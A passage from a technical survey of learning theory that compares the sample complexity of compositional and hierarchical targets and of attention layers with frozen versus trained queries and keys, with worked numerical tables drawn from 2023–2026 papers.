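*Deep Learning of Compositional Targets with Hierarchical Spectral Methods* (Tabanelli, Dandi and colleagues, 2026) adds another level and lets the number of features grow with the dimension. In the simplest version of its target, d^ε quadratic features feed into one quadratic function, and the label is a function g of the result. If g has degree p, the label has degree 4p in x, so a kernel needs order d^(4p) samples.

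The method estimates one level at a time, using the leading eigenvectors of a label-weighted matrix instead of gradient descent. It should need order d^(2+ε) samples. With ε = 1/2 and d = 1,000, there are about 32 features with 500,000 coefficients each. That makes 16 million unknowns, while d^(2.5) is 32 million. A kernel needs 10¹² samples even if g is linear. In simulations with 80 to 140 dimensions, the error dropped when the number of samples was near d^(2.5). However, the claim that the method recovers the first level depends on an unproved conjecture, and the supporting theorems cover only ε below 1/3.

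Random hierarchy models apply the same idea to strings of symbols. Each symbol expands into s symbols at the next level according to one of m rules, and after L levels the input has s^L symbols. A deep learner should need about m^L samples and a shallow one about m^(s^L). With m = 4, s = 2 and L = 4, these numbers are 256 and 4.3 billion. *Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining* (Ren, Dandi and colleagues, 2026) proves that deep networks can learn such models. One condition is that the lower layers can learn something about the label before the higher layers have learned anything. *Deep Networks Learn Deep Hierarchical Models* (2026) proves a related guarantee for residual networks trained layer by layer.

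*A Function-Space Dichotomy for Compositional Learning* (2026) compares the NTK with the best possible learning method at a fixed input dimension. The NTK needs exponentially more samples for some compositions that oscillate rapidly, but not for smooth ones. This comparison doesn't prove that gradient descent needs as few samples as the best method.

### Many directions of decreasing strength

A target can also consist of many features at the same level, some of which matter more than others. Defilippis, Krzakala and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal scaling laws in learning hierarchical multi-index models*, study labels of the form

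y = Σᵢ aᵢ gᵢ(⟨wᵢ, x⟩) + noise, with aᵢ proportional to i^(−γ).

The directions wᵢ are perpendicular to each other, and every gᵢ is an even function with a quadratic part, such as z² − 1. Here, "hierarchical" refers to the decreasing strengths, not to composition. The most interesting case is γ > 1/2, where the first few directions carry much of the variance.

In the average of y(xxᵀ − I) over n samples, the expected value along wᵢ is proportional to aᵢ, and so to i^(−γ). Sampling noise produces eigenvalues of order √(d/n). Direction i can be distinguished from the noise when i^(−γ) exceeds √(d/n), which means when n exceeds d·i^(2γ). The table applies this to γ = 1 and d = 1,000, ignoring constants and assuming an unlimited number of directions.

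| Direction i | Samples needed, d·i² | Share of the signal's variance in later directions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 39% |
| 2 | 4,000 | 24% |
| 3 | 9,000 | 17% |
| 10 | 100,000 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 10,000,000 | 0.6% |

With n samples, the learner has found about k = (n/d)^(1/(2γ)) directions. The variance in the remaining ones is the sum of i^(−2γ) over i > k, which is of order k^(1−2γ), or

(n/d)^(−1+1/(2γ)).

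Each direction already found adds an estimation error of about d/n, and k of these errors add up to the same order as the error from the directions not yet found. The total error therefore falls as a power of n, although the learner finds each direction at a sharp threshold in the number of samples. For γ = 1, the second direction needs four times as many samples as the first and removes 39% of the remaining variance. The hundredth needs only 2% more samples than the ninety-ninth and removes 1%, so the later steps merge into a smooth curve. If there are only m directions, the error falls as m·d/n once the learner has found them all.

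Defilippis and colleagues prove that no method can recover the directions at a faster rate, and that a spectral method achieves this rate even when γ and the functions gᵢ are unknown. A two-layer network achieves the same rate if its first layer starts from the spectral estimate and ridge regression fits its output weights. In simulations with ten directions in 2,000 dimensions and γ = 1, the error curve changed slope near n = 100d, as the formulas predict. The spectral method approximates the early steps of gradient descent, but the theorem doesn't cover networks whose first layer is learned by ordinary training.

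On the same target, a rotationally invariant kernel learns nothing from fewer than order d² samples and then learns the quadratic parts of all the directions together. At d = 1,000 this takes about a million samples, by which point the network has found the first 32 directions. The network's advantage shrinks if the functions gᵢ have no quadratic part. For He₄, whose noise sensitivity exponent is 2, the best known fast methods need d·i^(4γ) samples, so with γ = 1 the tenth direction takes ten million samples instead of 100,000.

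### Predicting when features appear

Each result so far covers a family of targets that theorists chose in advance. Two recent proposals are meant to give more general predictions, one based on the start of training and the other on its end.

Dandi, Vilucchio and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning as Neural Low-Degree Filtering*, replace training with a procedure derived from gradient descent with very small initial weights. At each layer, with features z(x), the procedure averages y·z(x)z(x)ᵀ over the training set and keeps the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues in absolute value, along with the average of y·z(x). It projects the features onto these directions and passes the result through a random nonlinear layer to produce the next layer's features. A linear model on the last layer's features makes the prediction.

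According to this theory, a feature appears once its correlation ρ with the label exceeds the sampling noise. With n samples, the noise is at most about r√(D/n), where D is the effective number of candidate features and r is their typical scale, so the threshold is about r²D/ρ² samples. Both D and r can be estimated from the data. Setting r = 1, D = d and ρ = i^(−γ) gives the d·i^(2γ) threshold derived above.

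Dandi and colleagues tested the prediction on the task of telling animals from vehicles in CIFAR-10 images. They compared eigenvectors computed from n images with those computed from 60,000. The overlaps rose sharply near the predicted thresholds, which supports the noise formula, but the experiment tested the procedure's own features rather than those of a trained network. In a separate experiment, they trained four hidden layers one after another, and each layer moved towards the procedure's features during its own training. Training all the layers together did not produce such a clear layer-by-layer sequence.

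The procedure beat random features, and with few images or few training steps it matched or beat gradient descent. Gradient descent did better with longer training on more images. The theory leaves out the reuse of samples and the correction of lower layers, so it finds nothing in the running example, which gradient descent can learn by reusing samples.

In *Mitigating the Curse of Detail*, Rubin, Davidovich and Ringel (2025) analyze networks at the end of training. After very long training with noise and weight decay, a network resembles a random draw from all networks, weighted by how well they fit the data. Learning the target then requires enough samples to outweigh the low probability that a network with random weights already matches it. Up to a factor that depends on the noise, the number of samples must be at least the negative logarithm of that probability. Rubin and colleagues estimate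 this logarithm for several patterns of feature learning and use the smallest estimate to predict how many samples are needed.

For the running example and a three-layer network with hidden widths N₁ and N₂, they compare three patterns:

- If no unit learns a feature, the cost is of order d³, as for a kernel.
- If M units in the second hidden layer align with ⟨w*, x⟩, each adds a cost of order d, and producing the label from them costs N₂/M. The total, Md + N₂/M, is smallest at M = √(N₂/d), where it is of order √(N₂d).
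- If units in the first hidden layer align with w* and the second layer aligns weakly with the whole target, the cost is of order (N₁N₂d)^(1/3).

When both widths are proportional to d, the two patterns with feature learning need on the order of d samples. The number of samples the second pattern needs grows with N₂ and reaches d³ at N₂ = d⁵, so under this scaling of the weights an extremely wide network becomes lazy.

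In experiments with three-layer networks of different dimensions, the curves of accuracy against n/d nearly coincided, which supports a sample count of order d. As N₁ increased, the number of aligned units in the first layer grew roughly as (N₁/d)^(1/3), until the alignment moved to the second layer as predicted. The method also gave the right growth rate for a small attention model. However, it predicts only growth rates, and several of its steps are heuristic. It doesn't predict how long a network must train to reach the predicted state. If the noise is very small, the network may overfit, which can make the method's lower bound on the number of samples uninformative.

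## Attention with frozen random queries and keys, 2023–2025

The networks in the previous sections receive a single vector and have separate weights for each of its coordinates. Language models receive a sequence, and their main component, the attention layer, applies the same weights at every position. Theorists can freeze some of these weights at random values too, which gives a model as easy to analyse as ordinary random features. The analysis explains why attention can handle long sequences with fewer samples than an ordinary network. It tells us much less about functions that compare different parts of a sequence, although attention is mainly used for such comparisons.

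### Queries, keys and values

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token as a vector of d numbers called its embedding. An attention layer moves information between tokens. It multiplies each vector by three weight matrices, which gives the token a query, a key and a value. The inner product of one token's query with another token's key is a score for how much the first token should draw on the second. A function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one. The output for the first token is the weighted average of all the values.

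With query matrix Q and key matrix K, the score of tokens x₀ and xᵢ is

⟨Qx₀, Kxᵢ⟩ = x₀ᵀWxᵢ, where W = QᵀK.

The score depends on the query and key matrices only through their product W. If W is the identity matrix, the score is the inner product of the two tokens, so similar tokens score highly. A layer usually has several heads, each with its own three matrices. A transformer, the architecture of current language models, alternates attention layers with two-layer networks (multilayer perceptrons, or MLPs) that process each token separately.

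### The random-feature attention model

Fu, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *What Can a Single Attention Layer Learn?*, studied one attention layer with M heads. Its input is a query token x₀ and N key tokens x₁, …, x_N, and its output is a single number. (In this section N is the number of key tokens, not a network's width.) All tokens have length one, and x̃ denotes a token with an extra coordinate equal to 1. Each head has a query-key matrix W_m with independent Gaussian entries, which stays frozen. Training changes only the value vectors v_m in

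f(x₀, …, x_N) = Σ_m (1/N) Σᵢ σ(x̃₀ᵀW_m x̃ᵢ) ⟨v_m, x̃ᵢ⟩.

Here σ is the ReLU, which replaces softmax to simplify the mathematics. The output is linear in the value vectors, so this is a fixed-feature model with M(d + 1) features, and reordering the key tokens doesn't change it. (*Random Feature Attention* (2021) describes an unrelated method, which uses random features to approximate softmax attention at a lower computing cost.)

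The targets are averages over the key tokens,

f*(x₀, …, x_N) = (1/N) Σᵢ F(x₀, xᵢ),

where F can be any function of two tokens with a convergent Taylor series. The main theorem bounds the excess risk, the amount by which the model's test loss exceeds that of the best function of this form. For a loss that changes by at most one when the prediction changes by one, the excess risk is at most of order

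√(B(f*)/n) + √(B(f*)·d²/M),

up to logarithms and a factor for the probability of failure. To compute B(f*), sort the terms of F by their degree r in x₀ and s in xᵢ. Each group of terms contributes the sum of its squared coefficients, multiplied by about k^4.5·4ᵏ, where k is the larger of r and s. A target with small coefficients and low degree thus has a small B(f*), and an error of ε takes about B(f*)/ε² samples. The theorem holds for any distribution of the tokens, including tokens that depend on each other.

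The second term in the bound arises because the number of heads, M, is finite. It becomes as small as the first when M is of order d²n, which at d = 1,000 means about a million heads for every training example. Other work also suggests that approximating some functions takes many random heads. *On the Benefits of Rank in Attention Layers* (2024) considers heads whose query-key matrix has rank one, so that the score uses one direction of each token. It bounds the number of heads needed, rather than the number of samples. Approximating a certain target with error ε requires more than about d^(1/(4ε)) such heads, and about d^(2/ε²) random ones suffice.

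### Why long sequences cost less

The natural comparison is with an ordinary random feature model that joins all N + 1 tokens into one long vector. Suppose the label depends only on the query token x₀ and equals ⟨β, x₀⟩ᵖ, where β has length one. Up to a factor polynomial in p, Fu and colleagues' bounds on the number of samples needed are of order 4ᵖ for random-feature attention and (N + 2)ᵖ for the ordinary model. The bound for attention is smaller by a factor of about (N/4)ᵖ, which is about 16,000 for 100 tokens and p = 3.

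The two kernels show where this comes from. The ordinary kernel is a function of the normalized inner product of two long vectors,

(⟨x₀, x₀′⟩ + ⟨x₁, x₁′⟩ + … + ⟨x_N, x_N′⟩ + 1)/(N + 2).

The query token contributes only one term of N + 2, and a function of degree p in that token receives a weight of order (N + 2)^(−p). In the attention kernel, the corresponding quantity for a pair of key tokens is

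(⟨x₀, x₀′⟩ + 1)(⟨xᵢ, xⱼ′⟩ + 1)/4,

which gives the query token the same weight however long the sequence is. The saving comes from the architecture alone, much as pooling improved convolutional kernels without any feature learning. It is a ratio of two upper bounds, so it isn't a proven gap. But in simulations with 16-dimensional tokens and a quadratic function of x₀, the ordinary model fell further behind as N rose from 4 to 16.

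The dimension d is absent from both sample counts because of how the labels are scaled. If tokens of length one spread evenly over all directions, ⟨β, x₀⟩ is typically about 1/√d, so the labels shrink as d grows. If β has length √d instead, the labels are of order one and B(f*) is larger by a factor of dᵖ. The count for attention is then (4d)ᵖ, which is the usual growth for a fixed-feature model and a target of degree p, consistent with the earlier results.

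### When one word changes the meaning

The ReLU model leaves out attention's sensitivity to single words. This matters for language because one word can reverse the meaning of a long sentence, so a useful set of features has to change noticeably when one word does. Bombari and Mondelli (2024), in *Towards Understanding the Word Sensitivity of Attention Layers*, measured the largest relative change in a model's features when one of N tokens changes. For ordinary random features, this change is at most of order 1/√N, or about 10% for 100 tokens and 3% for 1,000. Adding more random layers doesn't remove the decline. For random attention with softmax, the change stays above a constant if the embedding dimension is somewhat larger than the number of tokens.

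Softmax makes this possible because it exaggerates differences between scores. Bombari and Mondelli prove that, whichever token changes, some replacement vector in embedding space aligns with many of the other tokens under the random matrix W. Its scores are then so high that a constant fraction of the tokens put almost all their attention weight on it. The replacement need not correspond to any real word. Simulations on film reviews embedded with the language model BERT confirmed the decline for ordinary random features and showed an advantage of softmax over ReLU in the attention layer.

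The difference affects what the models can learn. In Bombari and Mondelli's setting, random attention features can learn to separate two texts that differ in one word and have different labels, while ordinary random features provably can't. Like the saving for long sequences, this is an advantage of one fixed-feature model over another.

### Comparing tokens with each other

Frozen attention is much less efficient when the label depends on how similar two tokens are. For the target

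(1/N) Σᵢ ⟨x₀, xᵢ⟩ᵖ,

the bound of Fu and colleagues is about (4d)ᵖ samples, again up to a factor polynomial in p. This time the factor dᵖ is present even though the tokens have length one. The inner product ⟨x₀, xᵢ⟩ equals x₀ᵀIxᵢ, where I is the identity matrix, and the squared entries of I add up to d.

The identity matrix is one direction in the d²-dimensional space of d × d matrices. A random W_m has a cosine of only about 1/d with it, or 0.001 at d = 1,000, so no head measures similarity to any useful degree. Rotating all the key tokens in the same way also leaves the model's kernel unchanged, so ⟨x₀, xᵢ⟩ is exactly as hard to learn as ⟨x₀, Rxᵢ⟩ for any fixed rotation R. The lower bounds for ordinary random features rest on the same kind of symmetry, which suggests that the growth with d is real, although the theorem gives only an upper bound.

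### Shifting the random matrices towards the identity

Trained query-key matrices often differ from random ones. Fu and colleagues plotted BERT's matrices and found that many have unusually large entries on the diagonal. Trockman and Kolter (2023), in *Mimetic Initialization of Self-Attention Layers*, had found the same in transformers trained on images, whose query-key products resemble a multiple of the identity plus noise, especially in the early layers. Initializing a small vision transformer with such matrices, along with a related change to the value weights, raised its accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 86.1% to 90.8%.

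This motivates a second frozen model, in which every query-key matrix is I + W_m, with W_m random as before. The score of a pair of tokens is ReLU(⟨x₀, xᵢ⟩ + g), where g is a random number with variance one. A weighted average over many heads can produce a nonlinear function of the similarity ⟨x₀, xᵢ⟩, much as the output layer does with hidden units after one large gradient step. Fitting such a function doesn't become harder as d grows.

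Fu and colleagues compare the two models on the target

(1/N) Σᵢ ⟨x₀, xᵢ⟩ᵖ⟨β, xᵢ⟩.

For an excess risk of 0.01, their bounds are about (4d)ᵖ samples without the shift and (8p + 48)^(p+3) with it. The second bound is large, but it doesn't depend on d.

| p | With the shift, any d | Without the shift, d = 1,000 | Dimension at which the bounds are equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.1 × 10⁹ | 1.6 × 10⁷ | 8,192 |
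| 3 | 1.4 × 10¹¹ | 6.4 × 10¹⁰ | 1,296 |
| 4 | 2.1 × 10¹³ | 2.6 × 10¹⁴ | 535 |

For p = 3, the bound is 72⁶ with the shift and (4d)³ without it, so the shift lowers the bound only when d is above about 1,300. Fu and colleagues give the reduction as a factor of (d/(2p + 12))ᵖ, which would be about 170,000 for p = 3 and d = 1,000. Their expression leaves out a factor of (8p + 48)³, about 370,000, because that factor doesn't depend on d. When it is included, the shift more than doubles the bound at d = 1,000.

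Both counts are upper bounds with unspecified constants, so the crossing point is only a rough guide. The fixed error of 0.01 also limits the comparison. If the tokens spread evenly over 1,000 dimensions, the labels for p = 3 are typically around a millionth, so a model that always predicts zero already achieves that error. The counts are useful only for inputs in which many tokens resemble each other.

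The same work reports a larger gap in another comparison, which has a similar weakness. For a target with cos(⟨x₀, xᵢ⟩) in place of the power, the bound without the shift grows exponentially in √d, while the shifted model's bound doesn't grow with d. Between −1 and 1, the polynomial 1 − t²/2 + t⁴/24 matches cos(t) to within about 0.0014. An unshifted model that learns this polynomial would therefore also reach an error of 0.01, and the same theorem then gives a bound of order d⁴. At this accuracy, the shift still removes the dependence on d, but the gap between the two bounds is polynomial in d rather than exponential in √d.

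The identity describes trained attention better in some types of model than in others. Trockman and Kolter found a less clear pattern in language models, where the diagonal is often negative, than in vision models. Saponati, Sager and colleagues compared many language models in *The underlying structures of self-attention* (2025). In those that read a whole text at once, such as BERT, the query-key matrices tend to be symmetric, so two tokens score each other about equally. Models that predict each token from earlier ones, such as GPT, LLaMA3 and Mistral, have less symmetric matrices in which a few columns are much larger than the rest. Saponati and colleagues attribute the difference to the training task, because models like BERT learn to predict either token in a pair from the other, while models like GPT learn only to predict the later token from the earlier one. Since the identity matrix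 is symmetric, a shift towards it fits BERT better than it fits the models behind current chatbots.

### Simulations with 16 tokens

Fu and colleagues tested the models with d = N = 16 and up to 4,096 training sequences of evenly spread tokens. Both attention models had 1,000 heads, and the ordinary random feature model had 17,000 hidden units, so all three models had the same number of trained parameters. The shift was four times the identity, larger than in the theorem. They scaled all labels to variance one.

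On averages of ⟨β, xᵢ⟩² and ⟨β, xᵢ⟩⁴, the ordinary model learned almost nothing. Both attention models did much better, and the unshifted one was more accurate. On the average of ⟨x₀, xᵢ⟩³⟨β, xᵢ⟩, which depends on similarity, the shifted model did better except at d = 8 with many samples. Its advantage was largest at d = 32. The shift thus began to help somewhere between 8 and 16 dimensions, far below the 1,296 at which the theoretical bounds cross. The stronger shift may explain part of this difference, but the bounds are evidently loose.

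Another simulation replaced ⟨x₀, xᵢ⟩ with ⟨x₀, Sxᵢ⟩, where S is a random matrix plus a multiple γ of the identity. The shift gave no advantage at γ = 0 and helped more as γ increased. It helps because the analyst has guessed which comparison between tokens matters. A layer with trained queries and keys could find that comparison in the data, and work from 2025 and 2026 calculates how many samples such layers need.

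### Freezing queries and keys in a whole transformer

Experiments on complete transformers appear to give a more favourable picture of frozen attention. Dong, Noci and colleagues (2025), in *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?*, trained a standard transformer and three variants:

- Frozen-QK keeps the query and key matrices at their random initial values and trains everything else.
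- Frozen-MLP keeps the MLPs at their random initial values and trains everything else.
- MixiT replaces the attention weights with a fixed random matrix for mixing positions, so that each position draws on the others in the same way whatever the input is. It trains everything else.

In the retrieval task, the model reads up to 30 pairs of symbols followed by the first symbol of one pair, and has to return that pair's second symbol. The k-hop task repeats a similar lookup up to 16 times. For language modelling, the measure is log perplexity, the average of −log(p), where p is the probability the model gives to the correct next token, so lower is better. The last row of the table shows how many bits of a random lookup table each model stored per trained parameter.

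| Measure | Standard | Frozen-MLP | Frozen-QK | MixiT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval accuracy | 100% | 100% | 97% | 11% |
| k-hop accuracy | 99.99% | 99.89% | 96.73% | 48.58% |
| Log perplexity, Wikitext | 2.78 | – | 3.07 | 3.73 |
| Log perplexity, Fineweb-edu | 3.05 | – | 3.16 | 4.08 |
| Bits per trained parameter | 2.98 | 1.13 | 2.25 | 2.18 |

On Wikitext, the standard model's log perplexity of 2.78 means that it is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 16 equally likely tokens. The equivalent figure is about 22 for Frozen-QK and 42 for MixiT. Freezing the queries and keys therefore does some harm, but much less than making attention independent of the input, as MixiT does. On Fineweb-edu, a collection of educational web pages, freezing does even less harm, and Frozen-QK trained 24% faster than the standard model.

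Several tasks don't need input-dependent attention. MixiT, which uses a fixed mixing pattern, matched or beat the standard transformer at adding ten-digit numbers, checking whether parentheses balance and judging whether a review is positive. It failed at retrieval because the position of the right answer changes from one sequence to the next, but the mixing pattern doesn't. Freezing the MLPs hardly affected retrieval but cut memorization per parameter by more than half.

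### Frozen weights without frozen features

Frozen-QK and random-feature attention both freeze the query and key weights, yet only random-feature attention is a fixed-feature model. Its tokens are the input itself, and they enter the frozen matrices unchanged, so no amount of training affects the scores. In Frozen-QK, the vectors that enter those matrices depend on trained weights. In the first layer, leaving aside the encoding of positions, two words with embeddings e_a and e_b have the score

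e_aᵀWe_b = ⟨Wᵀe_a, e_b⟩.

Training can't change W, but it can raise this score by turning e_b towards Wᵀe_a. In later layers, the trained values and MLPs of earlier layers also change the vectors used to compute the score. The attention pattern on a given text can therefore change throughout training.

Dong and colleagues found an induction head, a standard retrieval mechanism in fully trained transformers, in a two-layer Frozen-QK model trained on retrieval. In the first layer, each symbol attended to the one before it. A head in the second layer then used this information to find the symbol that came after the current symbol's earlier occurrence. MixiT also trains its embeddings and MLPs, so its features change too, but its mixing pattern stays fixed.

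An earlier experiment separates the two kinds of freezing more clearly. In *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, Zhong and Andreas (2024) froze all the inner layers of two-layer transformers, including the values and MLPs, and varied which of the remaining parts they trained. Training only the output layer gives a true fixed-feature model, whereas training the embeddings changes the features even though every inner weight stays random.

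| What training changes | Retrieval | Adding ten-digit numbers | Addition modulo 199, test pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output layer only | 17.7% | 27.3% | 0.4% |
| Embeddings only | 100% | 100% | 1.2% |
| Both | 100% | 100% | 100% |

In modular addition, random guessing is right about 0.5% of the time, so the fixed-feature model learned nothing that carried over to new pairs. When both parts were trained, the network solved all three tasks, and on retrieval it showed attention patterns like an induction head's. The random layers evidently contain usable circuits, and training finds an encoding of the input that activates them.

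In a memorization test, a network with random inner layers, in which only the embeddings were adapted, stored 0.41 bits per trained parameter, against 2.88 for a fully trained one. On a collection of simple children's stories, its average loss per token was 2.64 at width 512, compared with 1.35 for full training. A fully trained network of width 32 had roughly the same loss as the random one. When Dong and colleagues repeated the ten-digit addition with random inner layers, accuracy fell from 100% with two layers to 24% with eight. The vectors of different tokens become more alike as they pass through many random layers, which makes them harder for later layers to distinguish.

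Dong and colleagues also prove that one layer of frozen random queries and keys, followed by an MLP, can approximate any continuous function in which each output depends only on the current and earlier tokens. The proof treats the attention patterns as random features of the raw input, so it doesn't use the adaptation that makes Frozen-QK work in practice. It also doesn't bound the number of heads or samples needed, and the number of heads could be enormous.

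The experiments don't measure sample complexity either. Zhong and Andreas generated new training examples for every batch on all their algorithmic tasks except modular addition, which amounts to unlimited data. Dong and colleagues compared their variants on the same training sets, such as 40,000 sequences for retrieval. The difference between 97% and 100% accuracy at that size could mean that Frozen-QK needs a few more sequences than the standard transformer, or that it needs several times as many, by a factor that grows with the difficulty of the task. When they increased the number of pairs per sequence, Frozen-QK's accuracy fell sooner than the standard transformer's.

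## Attention with trained queries and keys, 2025–2026

Several papers from 2025 and 2026 calculate how many samples an attention layer with trained queries and keys needs. They simplify attention until the theory of hidden directions, or a closely related theory, applies. Most compare trained attention with a linear classifier, a fully connected network or another form of trained attention. Only one proves a lower bound for frozen attention, and that bound concerns the number of heads and the size of the weights, not the number of samples.

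### Attention as a multi-index model

Suppose an input has L tokens x₁, …, x_L with d numbers each, and the query and key matrices both consist of the same single row w. The score of tokens xᵢ and xⱼ is zᵢzⱼ, where zᵢ = ⟨w, xᵢ⟩. All L² attention weights therefore depend on only L numbers, or on PL numbers if the matrices have P rows.

Troiani, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental limits of learning in sequence multi-index models and deep attention networks*, show that in a stack of any number of such layers, the final attention weights still depend on the input only through the projections of the original tokens onto each layer's weight vectors. This is because each layer outputs mixtures of its input tokens, with weights determined by the scores. If the second layer has the weight vector w₂, for example, its projections are mixtures of the numbers ⟨w₂, xᵢ⟩. A function that depends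 on its input only through such projections, g(Wx₁, …, Wx_L), is called a sequence multi-index model.

Joining the tokens into one vector of length Ld turns the attention model into an ordinary multi-index model with PL directions. Each row of W appears once for every token, so the directions are not independent and contain only Pd unknown numbers. Troiani and colleagues use this link to carry over the theory for n proportional to d, both for the best possible learner and for the best known fast algorithm. With two attention layers, the weights of each layer become detectable at a different value of n/d. These thresholds describe the difficulty of the task itself, and the analysis does not involve gradient descent or a frozen model.

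### The sequence information exponent

The simplest case for gradient descent has Gaussian tokens xᵢ, one hidden direction w*, and a label g(z₁, …, z_L) that depends on the projections zᵢ = ⟨w*, xᵢ⟩. *Asymptotics of SGD in Sequence-Single Index Models and Single-Layer Attention Networks* (Arnaboldi, Loureiro and colleagues, 2025) extends the information exponent to this case. The sequence information exponent is the lowest positive total degree at which a product of Hermite polynomials, one for each token, correlates with the label. It determines how many samples online SGD needs for weak recovery.

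| Target | Exponent | Samples, without constants | At d = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| z₁ + z₂ + … + z_L | 1 | d | 1,000 |
| z₁z₂ | 2 | d log² d | 48,000 |
| He₃(z₁) | 3 | d² | 1,000,000 |
| He₁(z₁)He₄(z₂) + He₂(z₃)He₂(z₄) | 4 | d³ | 1,000,000,000 |

The counts grow with d, the dimension of one token, and leave out a factor that depends on L. The derivation replaces the random steps of SGD with a differential equation. It also assumes that the model can produce the Hermite terms of the target. An attention layer with scores zᵢzⱼ can't always do this, because its output stays the same when w changes sign. It can therefore learn only even targets, which excludes the running example, He₃(z₁).

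Transformers usually add a fixed vector to each token to mark its position. Arnaboldi and colleagues prove that such positional encodings never raise the exponent and sometimes lower it. For a sum of He₄(z₁) and 2He₄(z₂), opposite encodings for the two positions lower it from 4 to 2. However, their definition of weak recovery then also counts alignment of w with the encodings, which contain no information about w*. They also simulated a target that mixes content-based and position-based attention. For some mixtures, most runs ended in a position-based solution even though a content-based one had a lower loss.

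The paper also measures how much an attention-like model gains from using the same w for every token. The comparison is with a trained network that has a separate weight vector for each token, as a fully connected network does. If the exponent is 2, the target's quadratic part is described by an L × L matrix of coefficients. The separate weights then need more samples by a factor of order

(sum of all entries / largest eigenvalue in absolute value)².

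For the target He₂(z₁) + … + He₂(z_L), the matrix is the identity and the factor is L², or 10,000 for 100 tokens, whereas counting parameters would suggest only L. Simulations at d = 1,000 confirmed the L² growth. If the target is He₂(z₁) alone, the factor is 1, so sharing the weights does not help. For He₂(z₁) − He₂(z₂), the factor is zero because the two tokens' effects on the shared w cancel.

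### Finding a weak signal in a long sequence

Attention should help most when the informative token can be anywhere. *High-Dimensional Analysis of Single-Layer Attention for Sparse-Token Classification* (Barnfield, Cui and Lu, 2025) studies this case with a yes-or-no task. A negative example consists of L tokens of Gaussian noise. In a positive example, θξ is added to R of the tokens, where ξ is a fixed unit vector and θ is the signal strength. The positions of these R tokens vary between examples. An image with a small lesion somewhere in it has a similar structure.

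One linear baseline averages the tokens and applies a linear classifier. Along ξ, the average has signal θR/L and noise 1/√L, so the signal-to-noise ratio is θR/√L. For a fixed R, the classifier's error can vanish only if θ grows faster than √L. A second baseline concatenates the tokens into one long vector and needs an equally strong signal.

The attention model gives each token a softmax weight based on its inner product with a trained query vector q. If q points along ξ, a signal token scores about θ, while the largest of L noise scores is about √(2 log L). A signal slightly stronger than that is therefore enough to make the error vanish as L grows. For 1,000 tokens, √(2 log L) is 3.7 and √L is 32. With one signal token of strength 5 and equal numbers of positive and negative examples, the best classifier on averaged tokens is wrong 47% of the time. An attention layer with a perfect query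 and a very sharp softmax, which picks the highest-scoring token, is wrong about 9% of the time.

This advantage depends on softmax. Barnfield and colleagues prove that the model again needs θ of order √L if each token's weight is instead a fixed increasing function of its own score, with values between 0 and 1 and a positive value at zero. About half of the noise tokens have positive scores, and they all keep a substantial weight because no token's weight depends on the other tokens' scores.

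These figures assume an ideal query. To show that training can find a good one, the paper analyses a short procedure with n proportional to d and L fixed:

1. Set the query q, the output weights w and the offset to zero. The layer then averages all tokens equally.
2. Take one gradient step. This turns w partly towards ξ, but q stays at zero because its gradient is proportional to w.
3. Take a second step on q, using the same samples. The layer can now favour some tokens over others.
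4. Freeze q and fit w and the offset on fresh samples.

After the first step, the cosine of the angle between w and ξ is

s/√(s² + d/(nL)), with s = πθR/L,

where π is the share of positive examples. For one signal token of strength 5 among ten, with π = 1/2 and n = d, this is 0.62. For one among 1,000 it is only 0.08, because averaging dilutes the signal. The second step builds on this initial overlap. As n/d grows, the cosine between q and ξ approaches 1 or −1, and the remaining distance shrinks like d/n.

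A cosine near −1 is harmful because the layer then favours tokens that point away from the signal. The sign of the cosine depends on the loss, the class balance and the learning rates. With the logistic loss and rare positive examples, a large enough learning rate for the offset ensures that the cosine is positive. A query with too little alignment can also do harm, because it gives most of the weight to a few arbitrary tokens and loses the noise reduction from averaging. In some settings the error then stays above that of the linear classifiers, even with unlimited data for the final fit.

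Attention classifies more accurately than the linear classifiers when its query is well aligned. In simulations with 1,000-dimensional tokens, ten tokens per example and one signal token of strength 5, the trained attention layer made fewer errors than both linear classifiers. In this setting, if the classes are of equal size, no classifier that uses averaged tokens can have an error rate below 21%.

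The averaging baseline is equivalent to an attention layer whose query stays frozen at zero, so the result covers one kind of frozen attention. A single random query would probably do no better, because in 1,000 dimensions its cosine with ξ is about 0.03, close to the harmful case. But the proofs don't rule out that a layer combining a great many random heads could do better.

### Parities and a lower bound for frozen attention

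Han and Ghoshdastidar (2025) give a direct bound on frozen heads in *Attention Learning is Needed to Efficiently Learn Parity Function*. The label is a parity of k out of d uniformly random bits. A layer of M softmax attention heads with arbitrary frozen weights averages the heads' outputs and passes the result to a trained two-layer network.

With few heads, at least one bit receives little attention from all of them on most inputs. Flipping that bit hardly changes the vector that reaches the trained network, yet the label flips whenever the bit belongs to the parity. The network can respond only if its weights are large. If a and b are the lengths of the weight vectors in its two layers, the squared hinge loss for some parity is at least about

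(1 − 5abM²/d)²,

as long as M is small compared with d and the expression in brackets is positive. A predictor that always outputs zero has a loss of one.

The bound is weak. At d = 1,000 with three heads, it rules out a small loss only if ab is at most 22. With 15 heads, it doesn't rule one out even at ab = 1. The bound also assumes unlimited data, so it doesn't show that frozen attention needs more samples.

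Han and Ghoshdastidar prove that k trained heads are enough to learn the parity, with a number of trained parameters that doesn't depend on d. The comparison with the frozen heads is uneven, because the output network is frozen at weights that already compute a parity from the heads' average. The proof also doesn't show that the model learns quickly. The progress it guarantees per step shrinks like 2^(−d), which allows for around 10¹² steps at 40 bits.

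A later version of the paper considers the parity of two bits, known as sparse XOR, and includes experiments with limited data. The input had d bits, with d between 40 and 600, and the training set had between 1,000 and 10,000 examples. Han and Ghoshdastidar trained the model 50 times for each combination and tested it on 20,000 new examples. The results showed a visible boundary between success and failure, and the number of examples needed grew roughly in proportion to d. They prove that on the order of d⁴ examples are enough, which is about 10¹¹ for 600 bits.

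Growth in proportion to d doesn't improve on the published results for fully connected networks that the paper uses for comparison. A parity of two bits has a leap of 2, for which the leap conjecture of Abbe and colleagues also gives order d samples, up to logarithms. The gain over fully connected networks is therefore in the number of parameters. A rotationally invariant kernel needs order d² samples.

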